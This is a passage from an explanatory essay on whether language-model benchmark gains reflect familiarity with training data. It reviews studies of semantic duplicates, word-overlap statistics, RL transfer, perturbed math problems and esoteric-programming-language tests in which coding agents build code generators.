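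The 76% figure means that most CodeForces problems have at least one closely related problem in the training data. Far fewer may have a copy or a paraphrase there. We can't get that number from the table, because it counts pairs, and one test problem can belong to many pairs. The result is good evidence for the familiarity claim and weaker evidence of leaks.

The count is probably too low by the team's own definition. In a small human-labelled sample, the judge missed 30% of the cases where the CodeForces item was a special case of the training problem, but wrongly accepted only 4% of those where the training problem covered just part of the item. The team also searched only 1% of the base model's data. The closest match was a duplicate for just 28% of CodeForces problems, so most of the duplicates turned up further down the list, and a deeper search might well find more.

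Some of the duplicates would be poor examples to learn from. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and the matching function in the training data, written in C or a closely related language, multiplies by (4/3). These languages round 4/3 down to 1, so the function returns the wrong volume.

### Training on half a benchmark

To test whether duplicates raise scores, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter assistant version of Olmo 3, training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of extra ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the reasoning examples.

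The team trained a model on one half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. It also tested the model on a related benchmark as a control, since shallow generalization would not raise that score. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of detective stories. For ZebraLogic it was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and for MBPP it was HumanEval.

Some training sets contained exact copies of the test items, and others contained semantic duplicates. The MuSR duplicates had the same logic as the original mysteries but different stories. The ZebraLogic duplicates had new wording, shuffled clues or different categories, such as shapes instead of colours. For MBPP, Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote different programs to solve them.

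| Training data | Half used in training | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New stories, same logic | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Reworded, shuffled, new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
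| **MBPP:** none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded tasks, new programs | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model gained at least 20 points both on mysteries it had trained on and on those it hadn't, so memory of particular mysteries explains very little of the gain. A program assembles all of MuSR's mysteries from the same kinds of parts, such as a suspect's means, motive and opportunity, so the model may have learned a checklist that works on any of them. Results with a weaker teacher fit this explanation. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84% on MuSR, wrote the solutions instead of Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%, the trained model reached only 81% to 83%.

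Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR's stories had almost no effect, so extra training alone is unlikely to have produced the same result. However, none of those texts was a murder mystery like MuSR's.

The score on the control, True Detective, stayed flat, as expected if generalization is shallow. But Olmo 3 scores close to chance on that test, and a model that is mostly guessing could get moderately better at detective stories without its score changing. The team accepts that a flat score on such a control is only weak evidence that nothing carried over.

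The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Training on exact copies raised scores on both halves, but many of the "unseen" puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's training data. Training on reworded puzzles barely raised scores, and training on puzzles with all three changes combined lowered them by almost 9 points. The team suspects that the combined changes made the training puzzles too different from the real ones. A semantic duplicate evidently doesn't always help with the item it duplicates.

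On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied tasks, which looks like memorization. Training on reworded tasks produced the opposite of shallow generalization, because the model improved more on HumanEval (11.7 points) than on the unseen half of MBPP (7.2 points). With standard errors between 3 and 4 points on each score, the difference between those two gains could easily be chance. HumanEval is also very similar to MBPP, since both ask for short Python functions. Even so, only MuSR shows the full pattern in the paper's title.

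### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A developer would not normally train on half a benchmark, so the team ran a second experiment with fewer duplicates. It needed an estimate of how often they occur naturally. For MBPP, about 40% of the training texts in the most similar 0.1% were duplicates of the item in question, which gives a rate of

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples.

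The team then took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with new versions of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries. A second set had 500 exact copies instead, and a third had no duplicates. Three base models went through each set ten times. Afterwards the team tested them on the 125 mysteries that it had left out:

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
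|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 9.9 to 11.4 points on mysteries the models had never trained on, and all three gains were statistically significant. Each mystery has two suspects, so random guessing would score 50%, and Olmo 3 still scored about that after training without duplicates.

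The gain appeared late in Olmo 3. After five passes through the data, the models trained with and without duplicates scored almost the same on the unseen mysteries (56.5% and 57.4%). Over the next five passes, the model with duplicates improved by about 6 points and the model without them declined by about 6, so the decline accounts for more than half of the final gap.

The "realistic" duplicate rate is probably higher than the rate for a more typical benchmark. It comes from MBPP, a set of easy tasks that programmers often set each other, and the team applied it to a benchmark with no natural duplicates in the corpus. The team calls the estimate conservative, partly because the judge misses some duplicates. But at that rate, the duplicates of MBPP's 257 test items would together equal about 10% of all training examples, and code makes up only 6.9% of Olmo 3's main training mix. This is possible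 only if many examples count as duplicates of several items at once, or if the rate is much higher in the later training data, where programming exercises are common.

Frontier models could be affected more or less than these small ones. Their training sets may contain more duplicates, because they are larger and developers now often add rewritten versions of existing text. But a few hundred duplicates in a short round of fine-tuning may have a stronger effect than the same examples scattered through trillions of tokens. A larger model might also apply more of what it learns to other problems. Even at this scale, Qwen3's score on True Detective improved modestly after training with duplicates, which is a small sign of such transfer. Spiesberger's team describes recent benchmark gains as partly shallow but warns against taking its results as a debunking of language models.

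### Word overlap between a corpus and a test

Developers can also influence a benchmark score through their choice of ordinary documents. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, trained models from scratch on different collections of web text and asked whether a very simple statistic could predict the scores. The statistic compares how often each word occurs in a benchmark with how often it occurs in the training text:

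H = −Σ P_eval(w) × log P_pre(w)

Here P_eval(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P_pre(w) is the same share in the training text. The cross-entropy H is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in training. Suppose a benchmark contains only two distinct words, used equally often. With base-2 logarithms, H is 10 if each word makes up 1 in 1,024 words of the training text. If one of them makes up only 1 in 4,096, H rises to (10 + 12) / 2 = 11. Shuffling the benchmark's words would not change H, because it depends only on how often each word appears.

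Chung and Kim compared four collections. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen for their educational value, DCLM is another recent and heavily filtered collection, and C4 and OpenWebText are older. The models had between 400 million and 3.36 billion parameters and trained on up to 60 billion tokens, so they were very small by current standards. These are some of the results for a model with 1.33 billion parameters:

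| Benchmark | Training text | Cross-entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.87% |
| | DCLM | 11.55 | 63.17% |
| | C4 | 11.65 | 54.55% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | FineWeb-Edu | 11.20 | 40.21% |
| | DCLM | 11.06 | 40.75% |
| | C4 | 11.04 | 41.29% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | FineWeb-Edu | 11.36 | 25.89% |
| | DCLM | 11.41 | 24.96% |
| | C4 | 11.52 | 23.39% |

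In each case, the collection with the lowest cross-entropy produced the best score and the one with the highest produced the worst. The same was true of all eight benchmarks that Chung and Kim plotted for their largest model. About 99.9% of the words in these tests occurred somewhere in each collection, so the differences are in how often the words occur.

The usual order reversed on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Developers generally regard FineWeb-Edu and DCLM as better training text than C4, but C4 had the lowest cross-entropy on these two benchmarks and also the highest scores, which suggests that text quality was not all that mattered. The margins were small on HellaSwag. On PIQA, Chung and Kim repeated the comparison using their smallest model and five different samples from each of the three collections. C4's lead over FineWeb-Edu (67.5% to 65.6%) was larger than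 the variation between samples.

The MMLU results add little because all three models scored within two points of the 25% expected from guessing, with the model trained on C4 slightly below it. MMLU measured almost nothing that these models had learned, so the order of their scores is a poor guide to their knowledge.

A more general problem is that the collections differ in much more than word frequencies. A collection with many science lessons will use "photosynthesis" often, but it will also explain photosynthesis, and the explanations probably help more with a science test than the word does. Cross-entropy may therefore just be a proxy for how much a collection covers a benchmark's subject. Separating the effect of word frequencies from that of content would require changing the frequencies while keeping the content fixed. Chung and Kim suggest a similar experiment, using artificial text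 full of a benchmark's rare words, but they did not run it.

Their other main result has the same ambiguity. When they tripled the amount of FineWeb-Edu text from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens, the smallest model's score on ARC Easy rose from 57.0% to 62.4%, although the cross-entropy stayed at 11.19. They attribute the gain to the model training on each word more often, but it also trained on three times as many facts, arguments and examples.

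Chung and Kim found several tests where the statistic didn't predict scores. On BLiMP, which tests grammar, DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy, but training on it gave a score of 61%, against 80% or more for C4 and FineWeb-Edu. The statistic also didn't predict how well a model trained mostly on English would do in other languages. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the scores were all between 22% and 24%, too close together to show a pattern.

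Word overlap can show which collection suits a particular test, but it is a weak measure of whether the test's problems are new. Chung and Kim advise against using cross-entropy to compare benchmarks, and note that it doesn't even distinguish ARC Easy from the much harder ARC Challenge.

### How far narrow training carries

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how far any gains from reinforcement learning spread beyond the training material. They pooled 44,785 problems from existing benchmarks, converted each into a vector and sorted the vectors into three clusters. They then trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster.

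The remaining problems went into five equal groups, in order of their distance from the centre of the training problems. The team drew 80 test problems from each group and compared each trained model with the version that had no such training:

| Distance from the training problems | Change, 3B model | Change, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
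| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the losses in the last row, which they take as a sign that the training taught the models habits that hurt their performance elsewhere. With 80 problems per group, those losses amount to three problems for the smaller model and two for the larger one, and either could be due to chance.

The steady decline is stronger evidence than the losses. If distance made no difference, five results would come out in strictly falling order only once in 120 times, and both models' results did. But the models were tested on the same problems, so their results aren't independent. The groups may also differ in subject or difficulty. OMEGA, a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, avoids this weakness by fixing in advance how the test problems differ from the training ones.

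This experiment supports a limited form of the no-transfer claim. The 7B model would have gained about 7 points on a benchmark close to the training material, and little or nothing on a more distant one. But it gained 5 points on the middle group, so much of the improvement carried over to problems outside the core. The training set was also deliberately narrow. Developers who train on many kinds of problem at once leave fewer problems far from their training data.

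The same team found that reinforcement learning produced nearly the same scores whether the models practised on a benchmark's training questions or on its test questions. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 91.7% after practising on the training questions and 91.9% after practising on the test questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 74.0% either way. When the team instead trained the model to imitate correct answers on MATH, it scored much higher after practising on the test questions (64.2%) than on the training questions (23.6%).

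Chen and colleagues conclude that good results on unseen questions no longer show that a model trained by reinforcement learning can generalize. Another possible explanation is that this training may mainly bring out skills the model already has, since it rewards a correct final answer without prescribing how to reach it. On MATH, a tenth of the training questions produced nearly the whole gain (73.6%). If a model can learn all it can from such questions using the training set alone, adding the test questions to its training makes no difference. Like the MuSR result, this is what one would expect when both halves of a benchmark follow the same distribution.

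The team also trained separate models on each of five difficulty levels, and concluded that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones but not the reverse. Its results for the 7B model only faintly support this. Training on the hardest level raised the score on that level from 52% to 64%, but the model had practised those same problems. Scores on the four easier levels changed by −1 to +3.5 points, while training on the easiest level changed scores on the other four by 0 to +2.5 points. The smaller model's results in a follow-up test supported the conclusion more strongly, with an average of 78.5% after training on the hardest problems and 72% after training on the easiest. However, the team had used that same test to pick the best version of each model.

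### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a type of question without training it on copies of the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this "training on the test task". A developer who knows that customers will look at MMLU scores might add many multiple-choice questions from other sources to the training data. This breaks no rules, but it makes comparisons between models unfair if some developers do more of it than others.

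Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared more than 50 base models from before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored clearly higher on MMLU and GSM8K. This could have meant that developers had found better ways to train models in general.

To check, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice questions before testing it on MMLU, and on the same mathematical word problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, probably because the newer models had already had this kind of practice. The difference between the two groups largely disappeared.

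This kind of preparation explains why newer models outscore older ones trained with the same amount of computation. It doesn't explain why models trained with more computation score higher, because they still did after the adjustment. The work covers only models from before mid-2024, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning.

Small models tend to score about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would produce, and larger ones seem to acquire the ability abruptly at a certain size. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, much smaller models scored above chance, and scores rose more gradually with size. Chung and Kim's models may also have been stuck near 25% because they couldn't answer with the letter of the right option, even if they knew some chemistry.

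Preparing all models equally makes comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't turn MMLU into a test of novel problems. After fine-tuning, every model has practised the format, and the scores show which one uses that practice best.

### Bringing every task into the training data

Many people accept this evidence but don't think it matters much. They argue that a system can be useful without handling novel problems, because its developers can collect examples of every common task and train on them. An accountant with an ordinary tax return wants it done correctly and doesn't care whether the model reasoned from general principles or had seen 10,000 similar returns. On this view, training on the tasks in a test also prepares the model to do those tasks at work. Someone can fully accept that the gains don't transfer to novel problems and still expect models to take on a large share of paid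 work.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* concedes that this is a valid and fundamental objection to its own project. Spiesberger's team has two replies. The first is that developers who take this route should say so, because it departs from the assumptions of empirical risk minimization, the standard theory of learning from a random sample of cases. If developers keep adding material that resembles the tests, a high score mainly shows that they have covered the tests' subjects.

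The second reply is that even perfect interpolation may not be a practical substitute for the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The team doesn't develop this point, but tax work and research provide examples. In the first weeks after a tax rule changes, there are no worked returns to learn from. Research consists largely of problems without close precedents. A model that can't handle unfamiliar problems could still do most of an accountant's work, but very little of a scientist's.

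The strength of the objection depends partly on how many tasks developers would have to cover one by one. If training on one task helped with all similar tasks, a moderate number of examples might be enough for most work. In these experiments, training on MBPP helped with HumanEval, and the larger model in Chen and colleagues' study improved on problems somewhat different from those in its training set. But training on MuSR did not measurably improve Olmo 3's performance on another set of detective stories, so developers can't assume that training on one task will help with another just because the two look alike to people.

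## Experiments that move familiar problems into unfamiliar forms

Most AI companies keep their training data secret, so outside researchers can't search it for duplicates or retrain a model without part of it. They can instead take a kind of problem that a model solves reliably and present it in a form that requires the same reasoning but is rare in ordinary text. For example, they might ask for a sum in base 9 instead of base 10. If the model has learned the underlying method, its score should hold up, but if it relies on close training examples, its score should drop because the training data contains far fewer examples in the new form.

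### Unfamiliar or just harder

The altered problem may also be harder, in which case the score would drop even if familiarity made no difference. A rare form often needs more steps than a common one, and the extra steps alone can lower the score. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, and needs every step to be right, will solve about 82% of ten-step problems (0.98¹⁰) but only 36% of fifty-step ones (0.98⁵⁰).

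One remedy is to give people both versions too. Suppose a model drops from 95% to 60% and people drop from 90% to 70%. The part of the model's drop that people don't share is

(95 − 60) − (90 − 70) = 15 points

This estimate is rough because people also learned arithmetic in base 10. Their 20-point drop therefore reflects unfamiliarity as well as difficulty, and subtracting all of it may remove too much. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the altered items with familiar ones of equal difficulty, or by making items less familiar without adding work.

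For "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding steps are identical. The team later tested o1, an early "reasoning model" (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). It scored higher on such ciphers, but its accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 92% for the likeliest answers to 47% for the least likely. Also in 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks, such as by asking for sums in base 9, and found that models did consistently worse. They included simple questions to check that the models had understood each new rule. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and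 colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. In one variant, adding an irrelevant remark to each problem lowered scores by up to about 65 points, but by only 17.5 for o1-preview, another early reasoning model. Both reasoning models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

### Edits that break the method

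Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves its solution method intact. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) calls edits that preserve the method "simple perturbations" and edits that make it fail "hard perturbations."

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of x + 9/x when x is positive. A standard inequality gives 2√9 = 6, at x = 3. A simple edit replaces the 9 with 16, and the same inequality gives 8. A hard edit keeps the 9 but requires x to be at least 5. Now x = 3 is not allowed, and the smallest value is 5 + 9/5 = 6.8. The wording has hardly changed, but anyone who repeats the old method will answer 6.

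The benchmark applies both kinds of edit to 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, the set of competition problems. These are the results for two reasoning models of the time:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |

The simple edits made almost no difference to the scores, so these two models had not just memorized the answers. O1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard edits than on the simple ones, a difference of 46 problems out of 279, which is far more than chance would explain. But both models still solved more than three-quarters of the hard edits, where the original method no longer worked. A model that could only repeat that method would have failed nearly all of them.

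Unfamiliarity alone also can't explain the drop. *MATH-Perturb* and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), which tests models with altered numbers, both describe the hard versions as needing more difficult skills. In the example, the solver has to notice the new condition, see that it rules out x = 3, and work out what the expression does beyond that point. A student who had never seen the original would also find the edited version harder. Measuring how much this added difficulty contributed to the drop would have required human scores on both versions, or a set of ordinary problems as difficult as the edited ones.

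The wrong answers are better evidence than the size of the drop. A model that answers 6 in the example has very probably applied the old method, whereas a slip in arithmetic could produce almost any number. The researchers found models using learned techniques without checking that they still applied. This tendency was stronger when the prompt included the original problem and its solution as an example.

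People make this mistake too. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments of the 1940s, people who had practised a long method kept using it on problems with a much shorter solution. So when a model makes this mistake, it shows that the model has learned a habit from similar problems, but not that it is more prone to such habits than people are.

### Three kinds of distance from the training problems

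In OMEGA (2025), Yiyou Sun, Nouha Dziri and colleagues generated mathematics problems from templates, trained models on some kinds and tested them on others. They controlled for difficulty by comparing scores on the same test problems before and after training, so any gain has to come from the training.

They defined three ways a test problem can go beyond the training problems, borrowing the categories from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity. The examples here are simplified.

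**Exploratory** problems apply a known skill to a more complex case. A model might train on counting the rectangles that can be drawn using the corners of a regular octagon, then have to do the same for a regular twelve-sided polygon. Each pair of lines joining opposite corners gives one rectangle, so the octagon's four lines give six rectangles and the twelve-sided polygon's six lines give 15.

**Compositional** problems combine skills that the model has practised separately. For example, a model trained on quadratic equations and on greatest common divisors might have to find the greatest common divisor of the two solutions of x² − 30x + 216 = 0. The solutions are 12 and 18, so the answer is 6.

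**Transformative** problems look like the training problems but need a different idea. Suppose a model has learned to cover small boards with dominoes by trying different arrangements, and is then asked whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. Trying arrangements would take far too long. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no covering exists. This puzzle would be a poor test of a real model because it appears in many books, and a transformative test needs an idea that the model hasn't met in its training data.

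The team trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning. Scores rose clearly on the exploratory problems, much less on the compositional ones, and little or not at all on the transformative ones. Chen and colleagues had also found that gains shrank as test problems became less similar to the training problems.

A flat score could still mean either that nothing carried over from the training problems or that the test problems were too hard for a small model, whatever it had practised. Training the model directly on the transformative problems would help to distinguish these explanations, because success would show that the model has the capacity to solve them. Frontier models, which the team tested without extra training, also did much worse as problems became more complex, but that may reflect the problems' difficulty rather than their unfamiliarity.

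Later in 2025, several of the same researchers published DELTA, a similar study of programming problems. With long enough training, models went from almost no success to nearly perfect scores on some families of problems. The gains carried over to new combinations of skills better than in OMEGA, but models still did poorly on the transformative cases. Transfer evidently depends on the length of training, so OMEGA's results are not a fixed limit on reinforcement learning.

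### Ordinary problems in rare programming languages

Programming offers a much larger change of form, because the same task can be set in a language that almost nobody uses. In March 2026 Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, did this with five "esoteric" languages, which people invented as jokes or intellectual exercises. All five can in principle express any computation that Python can:

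- **Brainfuck** has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- **Befunge-98** programs are laid out on a grid, and execution can travel through it in any of four directions.
- **Whitespace** ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, so its programs are invisible.
- **Unlambda** has no variables and builds everything from functions applied to other functions.
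- **Shakespeare** programs are plays, in which "a big big cat" stands for the number 4.

The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. The easiest include adding two integers and reversing a string, and the hardest include multiplying matrices and converting Roman numerals. For each problem, a model must write a program in each language that passes six tests.

An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* compared scores of 85–95% on standard coding benchmarks with 0–11% on the esoteric tasks. This comparison changed both the problems and the languages. The revised paper also reports results for the same 80 problems in Python. GPT-5.4 (at its "xhigh" reasoning setting) and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one each. The best result in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine of the 80 problems. The models in the main experiments solved nothing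 above the easiest level.

Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting. The models always received documentation for the language. In some conditions they also got three solved examples, or up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter (the program that runs the code), with or without a second model acting as critic or planner. The solved examples added an average of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Feedback helped more, but it also revealed the inputs and expected outputs of the tests the program had to pass. Even with this feedback, GPT-5.4 solved only nine Befunge-98 problems and five Brainfuck problems.

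The paper attributes the failures mainly to scarce training data. GitHub, the largest host of public code, lists 684,596 projects under the topic "Python", 2,028 under "Brainfuck" and 11 under "Shakespeare". These counts miss the many projects without topic labels, but the differences are so large that a more careful count would still show far more Python projects.

But the languages are also hard to write programs in. In Python, adding b to a takes one short line. In Brainfuck, `[->+<]` adds the number in one cell to the number in the next, but handling the input and larger numbers is harder. Input arrives as character codes, so the digit 5 is read as 53. A cell holds only the numbers 0 to 255, and one of the six tests for "Sum Two Integers" is 999 + 1, so the program must store and add the digits separately. Another test is −50 + −25, which requires more code to handle negative numbers.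 The problem is in the easiest level because its algorithm is simple in an ordinary language.

Sharma and Chopra answer this objection by arguing that difficulty alone does not push frontier models down to single-digit scores, since AI systems have done well on Olympiad mathematics and have even contributed to open research problems. This reply is weak because those successes don't show how hard it is to write Brainfuck. An Olympiad proof needs clever ideas, while a long Brainfuck program needs perfect bookkeeping over thousands of symbols, and a system could be good at one and bad at the other.

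One of the researchers solved most of the problems in all five languages using only the documentation and an interpreter, so the tasks are probably solvable and the documentation adequate. But the paper has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how many problems a good programmer would solve under the models' conditions, without running any code.

The results also don't closely follow the amount of public code. Whitespace has more listed projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), yet no model solved any Whitespace problems, while models scored highest on Befunge-98. The failed Whitespace programs contained visible characters, such as an English introduction or the marks that chatbots put around code. The three solved examples for Whitespace were apparently problems from the benchmark itself, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them, but none did. This suggests that the models' difficulty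 was largely in producing a reply with only invisible characters, regardless of how well they understood the language.

The researchers acknowledge that a proper causal test would need artificial languages. An experimenter could design two equally complex languages, give a model many examples of one and few of the other, and compare the scores. This would hold difficulty constant, which a comparison between Python and Brainfuck can't do.

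### Agents that write a program to write the program

The 11% result was soon surpassed. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested coding agents, which are models with tools for editing files and running programs, on four of the five languages. It left out Unlambda because that language's interpreter was too slow.

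Each agent worked through the 80 problems for a language in a fixed order. It could run programs as often as it liked and submit up to three solutions per problem. It never saw the tests used for scoring, but it kept its files from one problem to the next. GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, so its scores give an idea of how much these conditions matter:

| Language | Best score with prompting | Score as an agent |
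|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

Both columns come from the same model at the same reasoning setting, so the improvement is probably due mainly to the harness. The first study measured what a model can write in a few replies without running anything itself, so it did not establish that the model was unable to solve the problems.

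Tools alone were not enough, however. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck in the earlier work, according to the project page for *EsoLang-Bench*. GPT-5.4 also ran inside Codex in the June study, but the page doesn't give the settings of the earlier run, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The researchers also revised the instructions. The first paper prints a Shakespeare program containing "You are 72" as a working solution, while the reference card in the second lists that sentence as invalid. Some of the gain on Shakespeare may therefore come from better documentation.

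The other agents varied widely:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average over four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 78.2% | 75.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 59.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 11.3% |

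Sharma and colleagues stress that the six agents' scores lie within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, but are spread over 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. Agents with similar scores on familiar work can therefore differ widely on unfamiliar work. For example, Sonnet scored only 0.4 points below Opus on SWE-bench Verified, but it solved 12 Brainfuck problems while Opus solved 64.

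The same figures also contain evidence against the no-transfer claim, because agents' scores on familiar tests correlate with their esoteric averages. The correlation is about 0.71 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.86 for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. It is about 0.42 for LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line.) Six agents are far too few for a precise estimate, and five of them come from two companies. Kimi K2.5 fits worst, and its result may be mislabelled, since the study's list of settings identifies it as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier model.

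The strongest agents did well on Brainfuck mostly by writing programs to generate it. Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly. For the fourth problem, "Sum Two Integers", it wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck. This generator tracked the current memory cell, named groups of cells, and had reusable routines for copying numbers and for decimal arithmetic. Its output was 24,500 characters long and passed. From then on, Opus kept the routines and added to them. GPT-5.4 built a very similar generator.

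The researchers call this metaprogramming, and the agents came up with it without any hint in their instructions. To measure its effect, the researchers reran the two strongest agents and required them to write the esoteric code directly. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 problems solved to 29, a loss of almost 63 percentage points, and Opus dropped from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98.

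To enforce the ban, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line, which agents also use to run small scripts for checking their work. Part of the drop could come from losing that access. Another comparison, which doesn't have this weakness, allowed generators but specified which language to write them in. Opus solved 64 problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved between 77 and 79 with each. So the agents did not depend on Python in particular, though all three languages are widely used and have plenty of public code.

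Without generators, GPT-5.4 still solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, about six times its best result in the first study. The agents could write more Brainfuck directly than the earlier scores implied, provided they had many chances to test and correct their code.

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether weaker agents were simply missing the idea. They gave three of them a written description of the strategy, and in a separate condition they added a library of Python routines based mainly on Opus's work. The library contained no solutions to the test problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

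| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice hardly helped, but the library raised Sonnet to the level of Opus. Sonnet could use the library's routines to solve dozens of problems but had not managed to build them itself. The routines were of little use to Haiku. It also stayed near the bottom whether it could run its programs three times per problem or an unlimited number of times.

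### Whether the workaround counts

One could read these results as vindicating the familiarity argument. The problems are standard exercises that every frontier model can solve in Python. The agents turned the unfamiliar task back into a Python task, and when the researchers prevented this, their scores fell by more than half. On this reading, the agents relied on a language that was well covered in their training data instead of learning to solve problems directly in Brainfuck.

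The opposite reading is that the agents' achievement was finding a way back to a familiar problem. Nobody told them to write a generator, and three of the other agents showed little sign of being able to build a good one. Human programmers do the same thing when they write in a convenient language and use a compiler to produce machine code, which almost nobody writes directly. Mathematicians also solve many new problems by turning them into old ones. Few human discoveries would count as novel if every part of them had to be unfamiliar.

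Both readings are partly right, because the benchmark contains two tasks. An agent must work out an algorithm for each of the 80 problems, which is familiar work, and build a reliable way to express algorithms in Brainfuck, which is unfamiliar. It has to do most of the unfamiliar work only once. Opus built number routines for the fourth problem and could reuse them in many of the later ones. A score of 79 out of 80 is therefore closer to one considerable success followed by many easier ones than to 79 separate successes on novel problems. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that results on different problems are linked in this way, and warn against treating their error margins as exact.

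Some of the later problems were not routine, though. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus had to compute the least common multiple of two numbers. It identified a way to combine its existing routine for the greatest common divisor with multiplication, then had trouble with the layout of the memory cells and switched to a simpler form of division. This resembles OMEGA's compositional problems, in which a model has to combine skills it has practised separately.

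Building the generator may not have been novel in the sense of having no adequate training example. Programmers have published tools that translate ordinary languages into Brainfuck, and compilers are a standard topic in computer science courses, so an agent might have adapted such a tool from memory. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the commercial models' training data. They claim only that the languages are rare compared with mainstream ones and that agents differ greatly in how well they adapt to them, and they make no formal claim of novelty.

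The workaround also depends on conditions that many novel problems lack. The agent has a complete and exact description of each language, it can run a program in an interpreter and find out within seconds whether it works, and a familiar language can express everything the unfamiliar one requires. A company's private programming language often meets all three conditions, so the June results are encouraging for that kind of work. But success with Brainfuck is weak evidence about problems like explaining a strange measurement, where a scientist may have no complete description of the system, no quick test of an idea, and no existing theory into which the problem can be translated.

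All the agents in the June study use models from early 2026 or before. Two of them solved most of the test, so it can measure little further improvement by the best agents. Sharma and Chopra plan to add at least 40 unpublished problems on 1 November 2026 and to repeat this every six months. New problems in the old languages will probably be fairly easy for an agent with a good generator. They also plan a private set, which should be more informative because it may include newly created languages, for which no one can have published a translator.

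## Fresh copies of old tests and what they show

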